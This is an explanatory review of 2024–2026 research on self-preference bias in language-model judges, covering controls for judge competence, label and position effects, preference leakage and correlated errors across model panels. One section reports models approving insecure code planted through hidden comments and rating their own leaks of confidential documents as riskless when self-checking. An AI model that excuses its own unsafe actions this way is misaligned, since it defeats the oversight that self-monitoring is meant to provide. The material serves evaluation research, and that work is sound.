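A model that gets a question wrong is probably also a poor judge of other answers to it. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 as 398 and then has to choose between 398 and the correct answer, 408. It may well repeat the mistake and pick 398, whoever wrote it. If it can't tell which is right and picks at random, it will still choose its own wrong answer half the time. The harmful self-preference rate counts both kinds of error as bias.

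Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer. For the same questions, they found answers from other models that were also worse than the reference, and had the judge compare those with the reference too:

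excess = probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for another model's losing answer

If a judge votes for its own losing answers 45% of the time and for other models' losing answers 41% of the time, only 4 percentage points of the 45% depend on who wrote the answer.

The team reran four earlier studies with this control, including both 2025 studies above and the news-summary experiments in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The reruns covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A statistically significant bias remained in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, including all six for translation and factual questions, two of eleven for math, and none of the four for news summaries.

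| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answers | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
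| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

The DBG score of 41.7 points belongs to the smallest Qwen model. It voted for losing answers about half the time whoever had written them, so it was effectively choosing at random. Random choice gives its own answers half the wins against those of a model 140 times its size, which is far more than they merit, and the excess is counted as self-preference in the DBG score.

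The average reduction of 89.6% makes the bias of the strongest judges look smaller than it is, because it includes judges whose bias fell below zero, which count as reductions of more than 100%. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its original measured bias on the three checkable tasks. On programming tasks, it went from one of the lowest measured biases to the highest. But some of these estimates come from very few cases, such as the 20 wrong answers for Qwen2.5-72B in math.

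One objection is that two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. A model that calculates 398 would vote for its own 398 but might reject another model's 412, and the difference would look like self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own answer. The results were similar but less precise. The check is less convincing for open-ended tasks, where outside models decided which answers had lost and a shared mistake is harder to define.

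The team also retested whether having judges reason before the verdict reduces self-preference. It helped some judges, but the Qwen models often showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had judges compare only answers of about the same quality. Twenty models each answered 100 general questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. A win counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

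An unbiased judge should not be expected to score 50% on this test, because some of its verdicts change when the answers swap places. The team therefore also had each judge compare pairs of equal answers by two other models, one of which they had designated in advance as the target:

bias = share of pairs where it picks its own answer both times − share of pairs where it picks the target answer both times

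If a judge picks its own answer both times in 90 of 200 pairs (45%) and the target's both times in 70 (35%), its bias is +10 percentage points.

Of the twenty models, eight significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, at +31 points (74% against 43%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, at −23 points (19% against 42%).

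A model's ability as a judge barely predicted its bias. The team gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and 13 of the models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these 13 favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four favored other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were in between. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either. The competence test matters because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad can look unbiased. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of almost exactly zero, but only because it nearly always changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

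The method's weak point is its scoring. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Some pairs counted as equal therefore probably weren't, and a model that usually writes better answers would more often have written the better answer in those pairs. This could explain some of the positive biases, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote good answers, so often picked the other model's. The main results held when the team made the margin stricter or looser. Three human experts who grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality agreed with the automatic method on 80% of pairs, most of which were deliberately difficult.

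Yang and colleagues also had four of the biased judges compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### How much of the bias is real

Two other studies from 2026 found no self-preference on average. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

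To separate these effects, Chae and colleagues split each score into parts:

score = overall average + judge's generosity + quality of the author's selections + self-preference

Suppose the overall average is 4.5, a judge usually scores 0.5 above average, and its own selections get 0.7 above average from all judges. Its expected score for its own selections is 5.7, so an actual score of 5.8 implies a self-preference of 0.1. The average self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale, excluding two judges that gave nearly the same score to everything.

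*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had one model judge its own summaries, and the model's scores were within 1.5 points of the consensus of three other judges. Disagreements about other models' work were much larger. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, rated Qwen3-235B's summaries 13 to 16 points above the consensus. The study had only one self-judging model and no human ratings, and it could not have detected a small bias.

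An average near zero can hide large biases in individual judges. Yang and colleagues measured twenty biases that averaged less than 2 points, although 17 were statistically significant. Chae and colleagues also found that the effect varied considerably from judge to judge. So the case that self-preference is noise is strong for weak judges and for claims about language models in general, but weaker for particular strong judges, several of which still favored their own answers after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for competence.

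The medical study is the best evidence that current frontier models have the bias, since all eight judges showed it, but the study has no control like the Evaluator Quality Baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol may, for example, give more weight to thorough sourcing than the other judges do. It would then write well-sourced answers and rank them highly, and it would rank similar answers from other models highly too. Whether that counts as bias is partly a matter of definition, but a developer who uses Sol to compare Sol with its competitors gets a distorted result either way.

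### Recognition and familiarity

The two best-known explanations of self-preference both date from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at telling their own summaries from others' also favored them more, and proposed that recognition drives the preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a text consists of words that the model would itself have considered likely:

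perplexity = e^(−average log probability per word)

If a model gives every word of a text a probability of one half, the text's perplexity is 2, and if the probability is one tenth, the perplexity is 10. (Models work with pieces of words rather than whole words.) Judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human raters did. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge's own text would have an advantage even if the judge didn't know who wrote it.

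Later results have weakened both explanations without ruling out either. Roytburg and colleagues used the news summaries, the original setting for the recognition theory, and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' losing summaries. But the other models were newer, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so their summaries may have been better.

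Chae and colleagues' experiment counts against familiarity as the explanation. Each model had typical choices, and a simple program could correctly identify, 51% of the time, which of the ten models had made a selection. A judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, but on average it didn't favor them. However, a list of story elements is very different from a paragraph of the model's own prose, and the pattern in the selections may have been too faint to affect the judge's verdicts.

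Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations on nine open models. They measured self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 indicate bias. Among the answers most familiar to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions, so familiarity may explain most of the bias on health questions but not on programming tasks. They also asked each judge which answers it had written. The bias was clearly stronger for answers that a judge identified as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 in programming. This supports the recognition explanation, but a judge may also guess that an answer is its own because it looks good.

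Writing style seems to matter. *Beyond the Surface* had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, and the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting makes an answer both less recognizable and less familiar, so the result doesn't favor either explanation.

When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges in the medical study which model had written each answer, the average bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. By contrast, Chae and colleagues found that telling judges that a selection was their own raised its score, an example of self-attribution bias. The medical study also included two models from each company. Judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did. If each judge had favored only its own answers, averaging across both models would have roughly halved the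 effect, to about 0.6 positions. So judges probably favored answers from their company's other model almost as much as their own, although Ansari and colleagues did not measure this separately. Shared training and shared standards would explain that more easily than a model recognizing its own work.

### From written answers to yes-or-no verdicts

Most of this evidence concerns free text, including the medical answers, the summaries, the translations and the answers that Yang and colleagues used. Differences in style, length or wording can lead a judge to prefer one text over another, but a bare verdict such as "harmful" reads the same whichever model produced it. The story-selection experiment is the closest to judging bare verdicts, and self-preference disappeared in it once the team controlled for quality and generosity.

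With bare verdicts, the Evaluator Quality Baseline would be zero by definition. Suppose a message is safe, but the frontier model called it harmful and the student called it safe. To apply the baseline, the engineers would replace the frontier model's wrong verdict with another model's wrong verdict. With only two labels, that verdict is also "harmful", so the judge would get the same prompt. Unless the prompt reveals which model gave each verdict, the judge cannot favor its own.

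The competence problem does carry over. Suppose again that human raters side with the student on 50 of the 80 disputed messages and with the frontier model on 30. The frontier model, shown both verdicts without names, picks its own on 26 of the 30 where it was right and on 38 of the 50 where it was wrong. It therefore picks its own verdict on 64 of the 80 messages, or 80%, while the raters sided with it on 37.5%. That gives it a DBG score of 42.5 points and a harmful self-preference rate of 76%. None of this requires a preference for its own output. The model misread 38 messages the same way twice, and the engineers would have got the same 64 verdicts if another model had made the original mistakes.

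Style and familiarity matter again if each verdict comes with a written explanation, because the frontier model would be comparing its own prose with prose from another source. The findings on free text would then apply.

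## When the frontier model grades its own verdicts

A verdict such as "reject" has almost no style for a judge to recognize, but a frontier model can still wrongly agree with its own verdict. It may repeat its original mistake. It may also see its earlier verdict in the conversation, or the prompt may identify which verdict is its own. If it compares several classifiers, it may favor one that was trained on its labels and learned its mistakes. Careful prompting fixes some of these problems, but not the repeated mistake.

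### Asking again and getting the same mistake

Suppose a student and its teacher disagree on 100 messages, and the student is right on 60 of them. The developers don't know this, so they have the teacher judge all 100 again. It repeats its verdict on 75 and changes it on 25. With only two labels, each changed verdict matches the student's, so the developers report that the student was right in 25% of the disputes instead of 60%.

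That 25% depends only on how often the teacher repeats its own verdicts. A student could have received the same score whether it was right on all 100 messages or on none. If the teacher were perfectly consistent, every student would score zero.

The changed verdicts are still useful if the teacher changes its wrong verdicts more often than its right ones. The 100 messages might split like this:

| | Student was right | Teacher was right | Total |
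|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher repeats its verdict | 39 | 36 | 75 |
| Teacher changes its verdict | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Here 21 of the 25 changes are corrections. But the teacher's second set of verdicts is right on only 57 messages (36 + 21), so the developers would have done better to accept the student's verdict every time. Even if all 25 changes had been corrections, 35 of the teacher's 60 mistakes would have remained.

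Repeated mistakes of this kind are common. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions of each alteration. The models were wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 cases. In 60% of these errors, the model's answers hardly varied between versions, and in nearly half, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

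When the answers varied, the model was wrong about a third of the time, compared with 6% when they were stable. If the teacher's verdict on a message varies, that is therefore a good reason to have a person read it. A stable verdict is weaker evidence in a dispute than the 6% suggests, because that figure covers all questions with stable answers, not just those on which another model disagreed.

More reasoning makes mistakes rarer but can make the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, eight times per question, on five sets of questions. With reasoning on, the share of questions that a model got wrong more often than right fell from about 37% to 14%. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning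 on. On a science test with four options, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the effect matters mainly for classifiers with more than two categories.

### An earlier verdict in the conversation

A developer may ask for the recheck in the same conversation, with the first verdict still on the screen. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested what this does to two-option questions. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also gave the answer of another model, along with that model's accuracy. (The other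 model was fictitious.)

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When its first answer was visible and the other model gave no advice, Gemma never changed its answer. When the other model disagreed, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if its own answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

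Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a separate test, the team asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with a wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma moved about 2.6 times as far toward the other model's opposing answer as that model's stated accuracy justified. Even when the prompt gave that accuracy as 50%, no better than guessing, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence in its own answer was above about 77%. Developers who show the teacher only the student's verdict could therefore get a result that is too favorable to the student.

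### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied AI agents that check their own work. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to judge an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. In a chat, the user and the assistant take turns. The team compared ratings of the same action in three positions: in a user turn at the start of a new conversation, in an earlier assistant turn, and in the same response as the rating. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four main datasets:

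- For code correctness, the models fixed bugs in real software and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. Automatic tests showed which fixes worked.
- For code risk, the team hid comments in the software that told the model to write something unsafe, such as an insecure database query. They kept only the code that followed these instructions, and the models rated its risk and decided whether to approve it.
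- For computer use, the models rated actions in 200 prepared situations, about half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- For confidential information, the models handled a company's email under pressure and could leak documents to outsiders.

In one of the code-risk tests, models were five times as likely to approve the unsafe code when the conversation presented it as their own. GPT-5 also became less accurate at rating its own bug fixes. In a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a working fix above a failing one. This fell to 92% when the fix was in an earlier assistant turn and 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in one response. It mainly overrated the failing fixes.

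Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large differences in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length made no consistent difference.

The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in rating GPT-5's bug fixes stayed at 99% when the fixes appeared in an assistant turn. Developers who test a self-checking system on another model's output could therefore miss the bias.

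Telling a model who wrote the code had much less effect. The team showed models the same insecure code in a new conversation and either said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or did not name an author. A model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

Code and emails contain far more detail than a one-word verdict. The test most similar to grading a verdict used multiple-choice questions, where models rated every option, picked one and rated them all again. The models tended to raise the rating of the option they had picked, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with code. The conversations were also short, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how strong the bias would be in long real-world tasks.

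### Labels that name the author

Chae and colleagues found no average self-preference when their judges rated story elements without labels, but they did find an effect of naming the author. For each of ten judges, they took 40 pairs of selections that the judge had rated about equally, one its own and one from another model. They then showed the judge each selection by itself, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

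The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and it made no difference who had really made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's. Six of them both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

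The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 equals about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly more than the half-point range in which Khullar and colleagues' ratings usually fell. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10, which is within that range. Khullar and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with a small label effect, but they show that it is much smaller than the effect of the model's own action appearing in the conversation.

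The tasks probably explain some of the remaining difference. Nobody can prove that one set of story elements is better than another, so a label can influence the score more. Insecure code contains a flaw that the judge can identify regardless of who wrote it. Chae and colleagues say it's unclear whether their effect would appear on tasks with checkable answers. Proposals labelled as the judge's own also got slightly lower scores for feasibility, so the label didn't always raise scores.

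A shift of this size changes a yes-or-no verdict only when the judge was already nearly undecided. Disputed messages are more likely than others to be close calls, so labels may matter more for them than they do on average.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on the judge's own work

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins studied judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. Such a judge gets a list of criteria, called a rubric, and decides whether an answer meets each one. Twelve models judged their own and each other's work on two tasks where a program could check the verdicts. One task had simple instructions such as "no commas", and the other had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. For each judge, the team calculated

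self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 20% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 2. On the programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it rarely passed other models' failures. Even a modest number of mistakes about its own code could therefore produce a high ratio. On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

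A better programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the team compared programs that the twelve judges had found about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio was still at least 7 in three of the four difficulty groups. The ratio for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group.

This control doesn't rule out that GPT-5 might make the same mistake about a problem when it writes a program and when it checks that program, even if the program is easy for the other eleven judges to grade.

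The study also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with partly subjective criteria. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than expected, given how strictly it scored other models. The reference was a majority vote of five models, not people. In all these tests, the judge read its own code or prose, not a bare verdict.

### Students that resemble their judge

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favor models trained on their output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the team trained separate student models on each set. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

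Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives the GPT-4o student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the average of the two figures. The preference leakage score averages this excess across both judges. With students based on the small model Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

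The bias was weaker when the judge was a different model related to the teacher, averaging 8.9% for judges from the same series and 2.8% for judges from a different series by the same company. The judges did no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, but in a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems.

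A classifier trained only on labels can't pick up its teacher's style. In the closest comparison, students learned from their teachers' choices between pairs of answers rather than from text the teachers had written, and the score fell to 5.2%.

A student can still learn its teacher's mistakes from labels alone. If the teacher then compares that student with an equally accurate classifier trained on human labels, it will probably rate the student higher, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

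When a frontier model judges disagreements between itself and a classifier trained on its verdicts, the classifier gains no advantage from resembling the model, because the disputed messages are by definition the ones where their verdicts differ.

### Five checks on a judge that grades itself

The simplest check is to ask the model again in a new conversation that contains the message and the category definitions but not the earlier verdict. The earlier verdict then can't influence the model by being visible, and Khullar and colleagues say that this avoids the failures they found. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also found that models miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from an outside source.

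A fresh context doesn't make the model a better reviewer, though. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6, compared with 21.7 for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1, too close to the new-session score to distinguish the two. An earlier version of the paper reported that new-session reviews clearly beat single reviews, but that advantage disappeared when Song excluded a run with unverifiable records. Even in a new session, Claude found only 27% of the planted errors.

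For a classifier, the fresh prompt is the same prompt the teacher originally answered. Repeating it measures how often the teacher agrees with itself, so the 75 repeated verdicts from the first example could all come from fresh conversations.

Hiding the source of each verdict removes the effect of author labels. The prompt should not call one verdict "yours" and the other "the classifier's", and it should leave out written explanations, which could reveal the author. Showing only one of the two verdicts is risky, because Gemma readily changed its answers to match opposing advice. It is probably better to show neither and ask only whether the message is harmful. Pombal, Rei and Martins found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they judged one answer against a criterion. Even with the sources hidden, the judge can still reach the same wrong conclusion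 from the message itself.

To test how much the labels matter, the developers use swapped attribution, running each dispute once with the true labels and once with the teacher's and student's labels swapped. Suppose the teacher sides with its real verdict on 80 of the 100 disputes under the true labels and on 70 when they are swapped. If no case moved the other way, the teacher's choice depended on the label in ten cases, and those ten should go to a person. On the other 70, the teacher chose its original verdict whatever the label. But its original verdict was right on only 40 of the 100 disputes, so at least 30 of those 70 choices are wrong, and swapping the labels can't show which ones.

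Developers can also swap the positions by placing the student's verdict in an assistant turn, as if the teacher had given it. This test may understate the bias, because Khullar and colleagues found that the effect often disappears when the output in the assistant turn comes from another model.

A judge from another model family can't favor its own earlier verdict, because it hasn't given one. It also avoids mistakes that only the teacher makes, which the prompt changes can't do. The judge should come from a different company if possible, because *Preference Leakage* found that judges also favor students whose teacher is a related model.

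Models from different families still share many mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered 4,264 of the test items in Zhang and colleagues' finance study. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 45 items. They were both wrong on 282, and on 159 of those each model was also highly consistent. A second model that confirms the teacher's verdict may therefore have misread the message in the same way. Using a panel of more models reduces this risk but does not remove it.

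The last check, a reference answer written by a person, is the only one that directly addresses the shared reasoning error. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with model answers, and added 40 math and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the answers. The team then had models pick the correct answer from pairs in which one was right and one was wrong. GPT-4o's kappa with the experts depended on whether it could answer the question itself:

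| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge on questions it couldn't answer, and it did worse when given its own answer as a reference. With a human-written reference, it judged these questions almost as well as the ones it could answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, judged better with human references than GPT-4o did without them.

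The correctness of the reference matters most. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked almost as well as human ones once people had verified them, with an average kappa across the judges of 0.61 against 0.69. Deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when the judges had no reference. This makes unverified references risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

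Reference answers save less work in classification than in grading long responses. A person can write one answer to a finance question and use it to grade any number of responses. But the reference answer to "Is this message harmful?" is "yes" or "no", and whoever writes it has already settled the dispute over that message. People can save some effort by giving the judge rulings for whole types of message, for example that threats between friends in a video game are safe. Someone still has to read enough disputed messages to know which rulings are needed, and the judge can still misapply them.

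## Using a third model or a panel of models as arbiter

Asking a third model is the cheapest way to settle a disagreement between a student and its teacher. With a yes-or-no label, the third model has to agree with one of them, so a majority vote among the three always matches the third model's verdict. The result is only as accurate as that model is on the disputed messages.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) used two models to tag 257 papers with the concerns about evaluation that each paper raised. The models chose the same tags for 217 papers, and a third model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, decided the other 40. It could also reject both proposals and write its own set of tags, which is sensible when there are more than two possible answers. In *Peerify* (2026), a person settled disagreements between GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about claims in peer reviews, and found both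 models wrong in about one in ten disputes.

### What the arbiter has to get right

Suppose again that a student and its teacher disagree on 100 messages and the student is right on 60. An arbiter that is right 80% of the time, whichever side is correct, credits the student with 48 of those 60 messages and with 8 of the 40 it got wrong. The developers report 56 wins for the student, which is close to the truth. If the student is right on a share s of the disputes and the arbiter's accuracy is a,

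share credited to the student = sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)

An arbiter with 50% accuracy gives each side half of the disputes, whatever s is, and a less accurate one tends to pick the wrong winner. High accuracy on all messages doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the disputed ones. An arbiter that is right on 95% of 1,000 messages makes 50 mistakes. If all 50 were among 80 disputed messages, it would be right on only 30 of those.

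The arbiter's mistakes must also not favor one side. Suppose it repeats half of the teacher's mistakes.

| Arbiter | Credited to the student where it was right (60) | Credited to the student where it was wrong (40) | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 80% of both kinds | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Repeats half of the teacher's mistakes, makes no others | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Repeats half of the teacher's mistakes, right on 80% of the rest | 24 | 8 | 32 |

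The arbiter in the second row is right on 70 of the 100 disputes, well above chance, but it sides with the teacher on 70 and the student on 30. It could never give the student a majority, because even if the student had been right on all 100 messages, the arbiter would have split them evenly.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Repeating half of the teacher's mistakes is not an extreme assumption. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim from their error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

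shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If a teacher is wrong on 5% of items and an arbiter on 10%, both would be wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 2.5%, so the arbiter repeats about half of the teacher's mistakes. It may repeat a smaller share of the teacher's mistakes on disputed items, because the student avoided those mistakes and other models may have too.

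The team tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their answers, after adjusting for a tendency to say yes. On three harder datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, compared with less than 3% on simple factual statements. The models answered without reasoning first, so current frontier models would probably make fewer mistakes.

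Choosing an arbiter from another model family did little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the shared errors came from the first term of the formula, which depends only on how often each model is wrong.

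A more accurate arbiter makes fewer mistakes, but other models may be more likely to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

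### Nine judges, about two votes

The reason to use a panel of models instead of a single arbiter is that a majority vote becomes more accurate with each pair of judges added, if every judge is right more often than not and their mistakes are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real panels fall short of that improvement.

Nine models from seven companies labeled 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI collection by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the most common label among 100 people. Qwen3-32B had the lowest error rate, 28.2%, and GPT-4o-mini the highest, 35.6%. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

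For each judge, Kohli wrote down a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, and then calculated the correlation between these lists for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys turns this into an effective number of votes for a panel of k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For this panel, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging nine unrelated votes divides the variance by nine, but averaging these nine divides it by only 2.18. The nine votes would count as nine if φ were 0 and as one if φ were 1. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

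Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, which has the same three labels, and on AlphaNLI, where the judges pick the likelier of two explanations.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Expected accuracy if errors were unrelated | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

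On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%.

The obvious remedies helped little. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges with a combined 1.93 effective votes. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies, and removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and expected accuracy.

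Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers, because two-thirds of the items came from the middle and upper ranges of human disagreement, and models were marked wrong for giving a common minority answer. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. By the same measure, ten human labels per item amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

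Larger and newer panels gave similar results. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 judges on the same three collections and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Another panel of 32 had 1.68 effective votes when it judged whether online comments were toxic, the task most like spotting harmful messages. The number depends on the measure. When they compared the judges with the full spread of human labels instead of a single correct label, and measured how varied the judges' deviations were, the panels on the three collections were worth 4.2 to 6.5 human votes. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with weaker, less similar ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but choosing the replacements required human labels.

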